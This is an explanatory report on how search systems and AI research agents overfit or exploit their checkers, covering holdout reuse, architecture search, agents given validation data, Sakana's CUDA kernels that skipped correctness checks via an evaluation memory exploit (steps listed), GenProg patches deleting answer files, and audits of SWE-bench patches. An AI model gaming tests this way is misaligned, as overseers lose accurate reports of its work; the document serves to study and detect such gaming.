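Dwork and colleagues proposed another way to reuse held-out data, called the reusable holdout. An analyst may explore the training data freely, but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm. One such algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the two sets. If the two values agree closely, it only confirms this; otherwise, it returns a figure with random noise added. The noise keeps any single held-out example from having much influence on the answer, so the analyst can't gradually reconstruct the data.

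Confirming an analyst's result reveals little about the held-out data, so the limit is on how often the analyst overfits and gets a numerical answer. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) puts the number of safe uses at roughly the square of the number of held-out examples. Doubling the held-out data therefore allows about four times as many uses, but this growth rate doesn't give the number of uses allowed for a particular data set.

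### Errors that fresh data can't remove

All these guarantees compare a design's score on one sample with its average score over many samples from the same source. That average can itself be wrong. A measured score has three parts:

measured score = true quality + systematic error + random error.

Random error changes from sample to sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Systematic error stays the same, because it comes from how the checker works or where its examples come from. A loophole present in every sample adds systematic error.

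The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, for example, would also pass on a million fresh batches of positive numbers.

The same thing can happen with classifiers. Suppose 1,000 of them are 90% accurate, and one more is only 70% accurate in real use but scores 95% on the test because it has learned to recognise a watermark that appears on every cat photograph from the test's source. The best of the 1,000 should score about 91.4%, so the watermark classifier is selected. On 5,000 fresh photographs from the same source, the best of the others falls back to about 90%, while the watermark classifier gets about 95% again. Testing on even more photographs from that source would make the 95% figure more precise, but it would still be misleading about accuracy in real use.

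Going from 1,000 equally good classifiers to 5,000 raises the best score expected through luck by only about 0.2 points. But if each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a loophole, the same increase raises the chance that at least one does from 63% to over 99%, and one may be enough for a flawed design to be picked as the best.

Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model accurately predicts the outcomes of past treatments, those treatments were assigned at random, and the evaluation uses separate data. The optimiser still picks a treatment with little data, for which the model predicts a large benefit when the real benefit is zero. Optimisers that exploit a learned simulator of a physical system, discussed later, can fail in the same way.

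Only a check that doesn't share a systematic error can detect it. Testing the ReLU kernel on a single negative input would have revealed its error, and testing the classifier on photographs without the watermark would reveal its reliance on the watermark.

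## Experiments on automated machine learning

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses software to make choices that engineers would otherwise make by hand. Its simplest form is *hyperparameter search*, which tunes settings that are fixed before training (hyperparameters), such as the size of the model or how fast it learns. A search program trains a model with each of many settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. It can pick settings at random, or use earlier results to choose which to try next, as in *Bayesian optimisation*. *Neural architecture search* does the same for a neural network's structure, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect.

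In both cases, people write the list of options in advance. *Research agents* built on language models have more freedom because they write and revise the training program itself. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them. AIDE grows a tree of program versions and works on the promising branches, The AI Scientist tries many separate ideas, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was told to keep refining a single line of work.

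AutoML makes it easy to measure how much a search inflates its own scores, because researchers can score the winning model again on data the search never used.

### Random designs as a baseline

An architecture search may succeed because its search method is good, or because almost any choice from its list of options would have scored well. Comparing the search with random choices from the same list helps distinguish these explanations.

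*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared random search with other ways of finding neural network architectures, for image recognition and for predicting the next word in a small collection of text. The text task was scored by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A random search that stopped unpromising candidates early tried more than 300 architectures and reached 56.4. The published figure for ENAS, a leading search method, was 56.3, but Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce it with the released code. Another method, DARTS, did better at 55.7. Random search had looked much weaker in earlier papers, partly because they let it try only one architecture in one case and eight in another.

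Li and Talwalkar also built a random search in which all candidates share one set of trained weights. It reached 55.5, slightly better than DARTS. When they repeated the search with different *random seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, the score worsened to 56.5. This one-point difference is larger than the gap between DARTS and the simpler random search. Most papers reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search. None of 12 architecture-search papers from major conferences supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

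In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested eight methods of searching for neural network architectures on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they used the same training recipe to train eight architectures found by the method and eight chosen at random from the same list of options. The random architectures did better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, searching improved accuracy by at most 0.69 percentage points. Changing the training recipe made a difference of more than three points.

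They also trained 214 random architectures from the options that DARTS uses. All of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. Retraining the same architecture with a different seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on average and by up to 0.39, so a lead of a few tenths of a point from a single run is weak evidence of a better design. However, these searches used only options that experts had already refined. A search with more freedom has more room both to improve and to go wrong.

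### Public test sets after years of reuse

Researchers have tuned their models against the same public test sets for years. In the worst case described in the previous section, this reuse could make the scores meaningless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

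On the new test images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recent models lost less accuracy than older ones. They should have lost the most if tuning to the old test images had caused the drop, since they came after the most tuning. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

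The comparison included two networks found by architecture search, so it is also an outside check on machine-generated designs. PNASNet fell from first place on the old ImageNet test to third on the new one, while NASNet rose from fourth to first. Both lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, as the human-designed networks did.

Competitions on the website Kaggle give a more direct test. Entrants see a public ranking while they work, but the organisers determine the final ranking by scoring entries only once, on separate data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

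Both studies mostly concern people who were trying to build good models. They show that reusing a test often does little harm in practice, but not that reuse is safe when a person or program sets out to exploit the test.

### How often tuning makes a model worse

A search can still pick the best setting even if that setting's validation score is inflated. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) therefore measures overtuning, which occurs when a search replaces the setting it currently ranks first with one that scores better on validation data but does worse on new data.

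Schneider and colleagues express the loss as a fraction of the largest improvement over the default setting that the search had reached. Suppose the default makes errors on 20% of new examples. At some point the search's leading setting makes errors on 15%, but the final choice makes errors on 16%. The search has lost one of the five percentage points it had gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final choice made errors on 21%, the figure would be 1.2, and the user would have done better to keep the default. They call any value above 1 severe.

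They applied this measure to seven published collections of tuning runs.

| Relative overtuning | Approximate share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Up to 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 20% |
| Above 1: worse than the default or first setting tried | 10% |

The shares exclude the about 38.5% of runs in which no leader beat the starting point on test data by more than 0.1 points (on a 0-to-100 scale). Severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs, plus any excluded runs that also finished below their starting point.

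Overtuning varied widely between collections. One had almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had severe cases. Small datasets were a large part of the problem. In an analysis of 14,400 runs with 500 settings each, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. *Cross-validation*, which rotates the part of the data used for validation and averages the scores, also helped. Five repetitions of a five-way rotation cut the odds by nearly 40% compared with a single split, but require 25 training runs per setting instead of one.

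Bayesian optimisation, a more sophisticated method than random search, overtuned slightly more often but by smaller amounts. Reserving extra data for the final choice, a possible remedy, made the results worse in an earlier study cited by Schneider and colleagues, because it left less data for the search.

### Medals lost by trusting the validation score

Research agents run into the same problem. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested AIDE and three agents of their own on MLE-bench lite, a set of 22 past Kaggle competitions. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor, and earned a medal if its final model scored well enough by the original competition's standards. The agents mostly used DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer language models have since overtaken.

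AIDE's validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while its results on the held-out test data levelled off and even slipped slightly. To measure how much this lowered the medal rate, Toledo and colleagues left each search unchanged but chose the final model by its test score. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, a substantial difference given that their best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts under the normal rules.

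They then used the test score to guide the search as well. This did not help two of the agents any further, so their whole loss came from the final choice. For the two agents that always worked on their best-scoring candidate so far, a better final choice recovered more than 60% of the loss.

The 9 to 13 points are probably an upper limit on what a better selection rule could recover. The same test score was used both to choose the model and to grade it, so some of the chosen models were lucky on the test data. A medal rate also exaggerates small differences, because a tiny drop in accuracy can move a model below the threshold for a medal. That exaggeration makes the result easier to reconcile with the Kaggle study, where the scores themselves showed little overfitting.

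Toledo and colleagues suggest submitting several of the highest-scoring models. The best of three submissions did about 10% better than the single top scorer. That works in a competition that counts the best entry, but an engineer who can deploy only one model still needs a way to choose among the three.

### Passing on a strategy in 32 tokens

If ordinary tuning does so little damage, the reason may be that successful recipes are too short to carry much information about individual validation examples. Bertran and colleagues turned this idea into a test that relies on an AI agent's ability to start again with no memory of earlier work, which a human researcher lacks.

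An agent called the explorer develops a model for a task and sees only the validation score of each attempt. A second agent reads the explorer's notes and compresses the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, the reproducer, receives this summary and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code or notes. If the reproducer's model does about as well as the explorer's, the strategy can't have depended on much detail from the validation set.

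All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, recognising images and modelling language. Bertran and colleagues ran the test at 41 checkpoints, the points where an explorer had set a new best score. The reproducer beat the explorer's validation score or came within 5% of it at 38 of these checkpoints. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and the third was on CIFAR-10.

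Reproducers with a blank summary performed only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. One 64-token summary just named a pre-trained language model and a few training settings. For a language-modelling recipe with about 30 non-standard choices, 16 tokens were enough. At eight tokens, performance fell sharply as the summary lost details such as the batch size.

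The explorers didn't need detailed scores either. In separate runs, they saw only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, which is the one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, their final models did as well as or slightly better than those of explorers that saw exact scores.

The 5% margin is wide, however. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, a reproducer with 89.3% would still count as a match. That 4.7-point gap is more than three times the range between the best and worst of Yang and colleagues' 214 random architectures. The test can show that most of a model's performance is real, but it can't confirm the last percentage point.

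### Giving agents the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They put the validation examples and their labels in the explorer's workspace and told it to maximise the validation score no matter what. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which makes memorising more rewarding. They cut the CIFAR-10 validation set, for instance, from 5,000 images to 200.

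The agents trained on the validation data by fine-tuning their models on it, mixing it into the training set, or switching to it entirely for a second phase of training. They did this even on the three tasks where only the instructions and the access had changed. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data.

The reproducers, this time with summaries of up to 128 tokens, couldn't match those inflated scores. Flagging every checkpoint where they failed to come within 5% of the explorer's validation score caught all 38 badly overfitted checkpoints, along with 6 of the other 64.

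The reproduction test doesn't need held-out data, so it could help when a team has none left. But it requires at least one more training run, and false alarms would be common where overfitting is rare. If 50 of 1,000 designs were badly overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, the test would flag all 50 and about 89 sound ones. A flag would then justify a closer look but wouldn't prove overfitting. Subtler cheating might also be harder to catch than training directly on the answers.

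The mild and severe results are compatible because the searches had very different access to the validation data. In ordinary tuning, the search gets a score for each attempt and has to infer from it what works. Noise in the scores can lead it to a slightly worse setting, as Schneider and colleagues found. An agent that can open the file can train on the answers themselves, which makes its validation score almost useless for predicting performance on new data. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) similarly distinguishes overtuning on noisy validation scores from a "more extreme and direct form", in which the model has seen the evaluation data during training. Because Bertran and colleagues changed the access and the instructions together, their experiment doesn't show how often agents would use the data without being pushed. Later sections cover how often current models cheat on tests.

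A model can also accidentally gain access to information it shouldn't have. A common mistake is to rescale all the data before splitting it, so that averages computed partly from the held-out examples affect the training data. Another is to build an input from the quantity the model should predict. Such leaks raise the final score, so the score won't reveal them.

Evaluations of AutoML agents rely almost entirely on final scores. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 agent-based systems in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*. All 23 used performance on the final task as the main measure of success. Twenty had some kind of intermediate check, such as a pass/fail test or a score that guided the search, but none systematically graded whether individual decisions were sound. None of the 23 measured how well the finished model performed on noisy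 or changed data.

Du and colleagues built an evaluation agent that reads the record of an AutoML run and scores each decision. To test it, they planted faults in 75 of 125 decisions. The agent caught 68 of the 75 and raised five false alarms. It tended to miss faults when the description of the decision gave no explicit sign of a problem. Real mistakes may be described less clearly than planted ones, so this first trial is encouraging but does not show how well the agent would perform in use.

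Keeping the data out of the agents' reach is a simpler protection. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues stored the validation examples outside the agents' workspace, so an agent could submit a model for scoring but couldn't read the examples. Zou and colleagues' benchmark also marks the scoring code as off limits to the agent.

### Test data the language model already knows

Blocking access to the file doesn't help if its contents were in the language model's original training data. Toledo and colleagues warn that the models they used may have been trained on information about their Kaggle competitions. Such a model could reproduce a winning approach instead of developing one, which would make the agent look more capable than it would be on a new problem.

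Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think memorised data doesn't explain their results. The explorers improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers did worse when the summaries became very short. Both suggest that the models didn't simply know the answers, but a model could remember part of a dataset and still improve gradually.

They also point to the small gaps between validation and held-out scores, but this evidence is less convincing for the public datasets. For most tasks, they made the two sets by randomly splitting a standard test set in half. If a language model's training data included that test set, it probably included both halves, which would inflate the model's scores on both by about the same amount.

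One of the eight tasks provides better evidence because it uses artificial gene-expression data that a program generated for the task. The 32-token summaries worked there at all four checkpoints, and memorised examples are unlikely to explain that result. Data collected after the model's training ended would allow the same check on realistic tasks.

A short summary can also refer to recipes that other researchers tuned on the same public test. A few words may be enough to describe a well-known CIFAR-10 recipe to an agent that has read about it, even though researchers spent years finding that recipe by trial and error on those images. The token count doesn't include that earlier use of the test. Recht and colleagues' results suggest that the harm is usually small, since most gains on the old images carried over to new ones.

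### Architectures found by ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch is a system of language-model agents that designs neural networks without a fixed list of options. Xu, Liu and colleagues used it to look for improvements on DeltaNet, a human-designed network for language (*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, 2025). DeltaNet uses linear attention, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as attention does in a standard Transformer.

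Training every candidate at full size would have taken too much compute, so the search worked in stages. ASI-Arch first trained 1,773 small versions and scored each on how well it predicted text, how it did on benchmarks, and how another language model rated qualities such as novelty and elegance. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained about 150 of them at 17 times the size, and report that 105 achieved state-of-the-art results in their own comparison at that scale. They then enlarged five further, to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained those.

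A language model learns by predicting the next token, so in this kind of search, a network that lets information leak back from later tokens gets an excellent score without predicting anything. ASI-Arch stops any run with a suspiciously low error. At the second stage, it also changes the later tokens in a text and checks that the network's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same. This check exposes leaks that testing on fresh text would miss.

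The final comparison included six benchmarks that were not used in the search. The table shows gains in average accuracy over DeltaNet, calculated from Xu and colleagues' results. Mamba2 is a human-designed competitor.

| Network | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | +0.71 points | −0.13 points |
| Best ASI-Arch design overall | +1.52 points | +0.25 points |
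| Average of the five ASI-Arch finalists | +0.77 points | +0.29 points |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's margin of 0.34. Xu and colleagues say the results on the new benchmarks confirm that the gains don't come from overfitting. The gains remained positive on average but shrank by more than half for the finalists as a group and by more than 80% for the best design.

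Selection would produce that pattern, but it may not be the only cause. Mamba2, which ASI-Arch didn't select, also lost its advantage on the new benchmarks. Those benchmarks may be worse at separating good networks from slightly better ones.

The remaining gain is also small enough for chance to matter. Scores on one of the new benchmarks, QA4MRE, move in steps of about 0.83 points, which implies 120 questions. If DeltaNet had answered two more of those questions correctly, the finalists' average gain on the new benchmarks would have been close to zero.

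The count of 105 successful designs also needs careful interpretation. Xu and colleagues emphasise that it grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and take this as a sign that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. But the count would grow the same way if every attempt had the same chance of meeting a fixed threshold, even if the system never learned from its earlier results.

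Xu and colleagues repeated the whole search twice on a smaller scale, and the two runs improved at nearly the same rate. This is evidence that the search process is repeatable, but not that the original finalists are better than DeltaNet. Testing that would require training the finalists and DeltaNet several times with different seeds and comparing them on benchmarks nobody has used to choose between them. Outside groups can do this because Xu and colleagues have released the code for all 105 architectures.

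## Case reports of designs that exploited their test

Understanding why a checker passed a bad design usually requires examining individual cases, because averages over many runs rarely show it. The earliest well-documented cases come from *evolutionary search*, which scores a population of random designs, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

### A tone detector fitted to one chip

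Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used evolutionary search to configure a 10-by-10 corner of an FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or external timing parts, and its cells react about 100,000 times faster than the waves they had to time.

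The checker loaded each candidate onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order. It scored each candidate by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. These unconnected cells were probably affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range it was exposed to during the search, but its output flickered when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or open windows cooled it to 23.5°C.

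Thompson suspected that the design would fail on another chip of the same model, but tested it only in a different area of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. After another 100 generations there, it performed perfectly again. As a lasting remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

This circuit performed its task, unlike the sorting routine with stored answers. But an engineer would want a design that works on any chip of that model, and the checker had tested the circuit on only one.

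### An oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a circuit that produces a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The checker sampled the output 20 times over 2 milliseconds and rewarded a strong signal, a frequency near the target and a steady frequency. Layzell had first tried rewarding only true oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve. The revised score therefore gave credit for a strong output even if it was noise.

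Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal with an unstable frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Layzell had given no credit for frequencies up to 60 Hz, to exclude interference from British mains electricity at 50 Hz, but the computers' signals were well above that limit.

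Even some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because it gave them a path to ground.

Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, so they treated the radios as a discovery rather than a fault. Someone who only wanted an oscillator could have measured for longer than 2 milliseconds, which would probably have lowered the radios' scores.

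### Repairs that removed the program's work

GenProg uses evolutionary search to repair faulty programs. Its users write a set of tests, and the versions of the program that pass the most tests get the most offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts three cases in which this went wrong.

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg, an automated bug-fixing tool, a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list, which passed because it has nothing out of order. Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught this.

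Another set of tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once. The researchers read these programs and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test code gave full marks when the files were missing, so every other program benefited too.

In a third project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time.

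The researchers responded by changing the score or banning the behaviour, and Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced working repairs.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Language models have since given this kind of search much better starting candidates. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI released a system in which several models write GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The system shows the models the fastest correct kernels so far and prompts them for better ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 250 problems in KernelBench. The checker, as is usual for kernels, compared each kernel with the PyTorch reference and then timed it.

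According to the report, the system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of the 250 problems. The reported median speed-up was 1.52 times on those 186 and 1.34 times on all 250. For a few operations, the claimed speed-up was 50 times or more.

A Twitter user called @main_horse tested the published kernels and helped to show that some results were false. The system had found what Sakana called a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company's correction doesn't explain the mechanism, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this type:

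1. The checker runs the reference, which leaves the right answers in the processor's memory.
2. The kernel's output goes in the same block of memory.
3. The kernel does nothing.
4. The checker reads the old answers from that block and passes the kernel.

Sakana knew about the danger before the release. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had already thrown out some early results because the system reused output from a PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also say they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for signs of exploitation.

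The corrected report says the memory exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases". Sakana's public apology, which Halfacree quotes, says "a number of cases" and adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's problems. The company strengthened the checker and promised revised results.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues tested a new version of the system on 200 of the problems in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 once they excluded the problems they considered compromised. The excluded problems include all four multi-operation problems that the first report had highlighted, for which it had claimed speed-ups of 7 to 85 times.

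Some of the excluded kernels give correct answers, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't measure cheating alone. One problem multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The reference performs the full multiplication, zeros included, while the generated kernel scales each row and is 51 times faster. The kernel does save time, but only compared with a badly written reference. Another problem applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. The kernel writes out that constant and is 124 times faster, but the operation has no practical use.

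One such result raises an average over 200 problems by about 0.6 but barely changes the median. The first report's medians may therefore be more accurate than its 50-fold claims.

The new checker tests kernels on several input sizes and starting states and measures time in more than one way. The best new kernels were about 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. Some of them still lost speed on input sizes that the search hadn't used, so better correctness tests didn't stop the search from overfitting its timing test.

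### A kernel that was 104 times faster

Wafer is a startup whose AI agent writes GPU kernels. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel for AMD's MI300X processor that combined matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets random entries to zero during training) and softmax. The checker accepted errors of up to 0.001, about 16 times the size of a typical correct output, which was about 0.00006 because each softmax row had 16,384 numbers. The KernelBench problem that a kernel could pass by returning zeros had a similar flaw.

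The kernel requested 256 bytes over the processor's limit for fast on-chip memory, but the version of AMD's software that Wafer was using didn't report an error. The kernel read whatever was in the memory beyond the limit, returned garbage in 0.02 milliseconds and passed the test with a recorded speed-up of 104 times.

Wafer's engineers noticed the problem because the kernel's time of 0.02 milliseconds was impossible. The matrix multiplication alone takes about 34 billion operations, which would need a far faster processor to finish in that time. They reran their existing checks by hand, and the kernel still passed. It crashed immediately on a newer version of AMD's software, because that version rejects oversized memory requests.

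The existing checks ran each kernel several times to compare timings but threw away the outputs. Wafer now also compares the outputs and rejects a kernel if they differ by even one bit. The faulty kernel fails this check because the contents of the extra memory change between runs.

This check would pass a kernel that always returns zeros, because its output is repeatable and within the 0.001 tolerance. It would also reject correct kernels whose rounding varies from run to run.

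Wafer calls the episode reward hacking, but it looks more like an honest mistake. The code contains the whole calculation, and a human programmer could easily have requested slightly too much memory. The error got through a weak test, and the code then received a very high score because it failed quickly.

### Common causes and the clues that exposed them

| Design | Weakness in the check | What exposed it |
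|---|---|---|
| Tone detector | Used one area of one chip | Cells with no connection to the output still mattered |
| Radio | Gave credit for noise, including noise from outside | Unsteady signal on an oscilloscope |
| GenProg's deleted answers | Let programs delete the answer files | Many perfect scores at once |
| CUDA Engineer | Let kernels exploit the evaluation code's memory | Tests by an outsider |
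| Wafer's kernel | Tolerance larger than the answers | Physically impossible speed |

The radio circuits succeeded because the test environment leaked a ready-made signal. The order of test cases can also leak information. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always alternated the two, so the winning neural networks ignored the objects and reversed their previous answer each time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

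Other tests measured a by-product of the work. For example, a test that checks only whether a sorting program's output is in order will also pass an empty list. Simulators can also introduce errors that designs exploit. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that penalised large forces on the aircraft. Some designs produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the design got a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect designs appeared almost immediately.

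The deleted answer files and the memory exploit were possible because the design and its checker shared files or memory. NIST, the US standards institute, considers loopholes a particularly acute problem in tests of AI agents, which can often write and run code. Keeping the answers where the design can't access them prevents this kind of exploit. For kernels, the checker can also fill the output memory with meaningless values before each run, so that a kernel that does nothing returns those values.

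An implausibly good result is the easiest of these clues to look for, and software can partly automate the search. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is suspect.

That limit assumes the full calculation is necessary. A kernel with a legitimate shortcut, like the one for diagonal matrices, could beat it and still be correct. A wrong kernel that is only slightly faster than the reference wouldn't look suspicious. Thompson's circuit didn't have a suspicious score either, and Thompson found its weaknesses only because he took it apart and moved it.

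### Why case reports can't give a rate

Calculating how often passing designs exploit their test requires counting both the exploits and all the designs that passed, and case reports seldom give both numbers. Bird and Layzell report 20 runs and ten successes, but say only that "some" circuits were radios. Sakana released about 17,000 kernels that had passed its checker, but did not say how many had used the memory exploit. Wafer describes one kernel. Lehman and colleagues asked other researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, but their collection does not show how many experiments went as planned.

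Published cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the exploits that someone noticed. Suppose that 100 designs exploit their tests, ten with implausibly high scores and 90 with believable ones. If engineers catch nine of the ten but only three of the 90, then 75% of the known cases will have implausible scores, compared with 10% of all cases. People who learn from the known cases may then look for 100-fold speed-ups and overlook an incorrect kernel that is 20% faster.

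Even the cases that people catch often stay private. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers in their field never published most such surprises because they saw them as bugs to fix before the real experiment. Companies have another reason not to publish, since doing so means admitting that their own checks failed. A rise in published cases could therefore mean that exploits have become more common, or only that more people are looking for them and willing to report them.

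## Audits that re-check accepted programs

An audit can estimate the share of accepted designs that are wrong, which case reports leave out. The auditors take all or a sample of the designs that a checker accepted, apply a stronger checker and count the false accepts. The stronger checker may be a larger set of tests, a comparison with a reference design or a person who knows the software well. It can be slow because it is applied only to finished designs, not to every candidate the search tried. Audits of AI-written circuits, described later, use the same method.

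The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on the candidates as well as the checker. Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. Given 500 correct and 500 wrong programs, it accepts 550, of which 9% are wrong. Given 50 correct and 950 wrong, it accepts 145, of which 66% are wrong. Tests that work well for careful programmers can therefore accept mostly wrong programs when the candidates come from a search that rarely produces correct ones.

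### Program repair before language models

GenProg is the bug-fixing tool that once made a sorting program return an empty list. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues audited those patches (changes to a program's code), along with patches from two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015).

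Qi and colleagues first checked whether the patched programs gave the right output on the same tests that had accepted them. Most did not, and some of the tests had checked only that the program returned exit code 0, which signals a normal finish. They then examined the patches that did give the right outputs, and found or wrote a test that exposed the fault in each incorrect one.

| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Right output on the original tests | Correct repair |
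|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (built for the audit) | 27 | 3 |

GenProg often produced several patches for one defect. Of the 110 that passed the original tests properly, 104 only removed some of the program's functionality. Some patches from the three tools also created security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only delete code, force a condition to be true or false, or make a function return early, to show how little the more elaborate searches had added. It did at least as well as the other three tools.

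When rerun with corrected test scripts and extra tests that exposed the earlier faults, GenProg produced no patches. The better tests removed the false accepts, but the search still couldn't find correct repairs. GenProg's list of possible changes may have included no correct repair for most of these defects. A later tool's list included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's included only three of those.

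Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same problem with held-out tests. They collected 998 faulty programs from an introductory programming course. Each had two independent sets of tests, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that software generated from a model solution. A repair tool used one set to build its patch, and the researchers then tested the patch on the other set.

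The patches often broke behaviour that the first set of tests didn't cover. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg and RSRepair were as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. More thorough tests led to better patches, and the instructor's tests led to better patches than the generated tests did. The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, and the tools did no worse. The programs were very small, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the comparison may not hold for professional software.

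### Patches that pass SWE-bench

Language models now write most automatic repairs, and the best-known test of these repairs is SWE-bench Verified. It contains 500 real problem reports, called issues, from 12 Python projects. An AI agent reads the issue and the code and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) audited 877 passing patches from three agents. They first ran all of each project's tests, instead of only those in the changed files, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

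Next they used a language model to write tests meant to show differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the developers' patch. Their tool, PatchDiff, kept a test only if one patch passed it in all 20 runs and the other failed it at least once. It found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

One accepted patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy raised an error when creating a point with ordinary coordinates because a check wrongly identified them as imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept coordinates that were imaginary. The developers had instead corrected the check.

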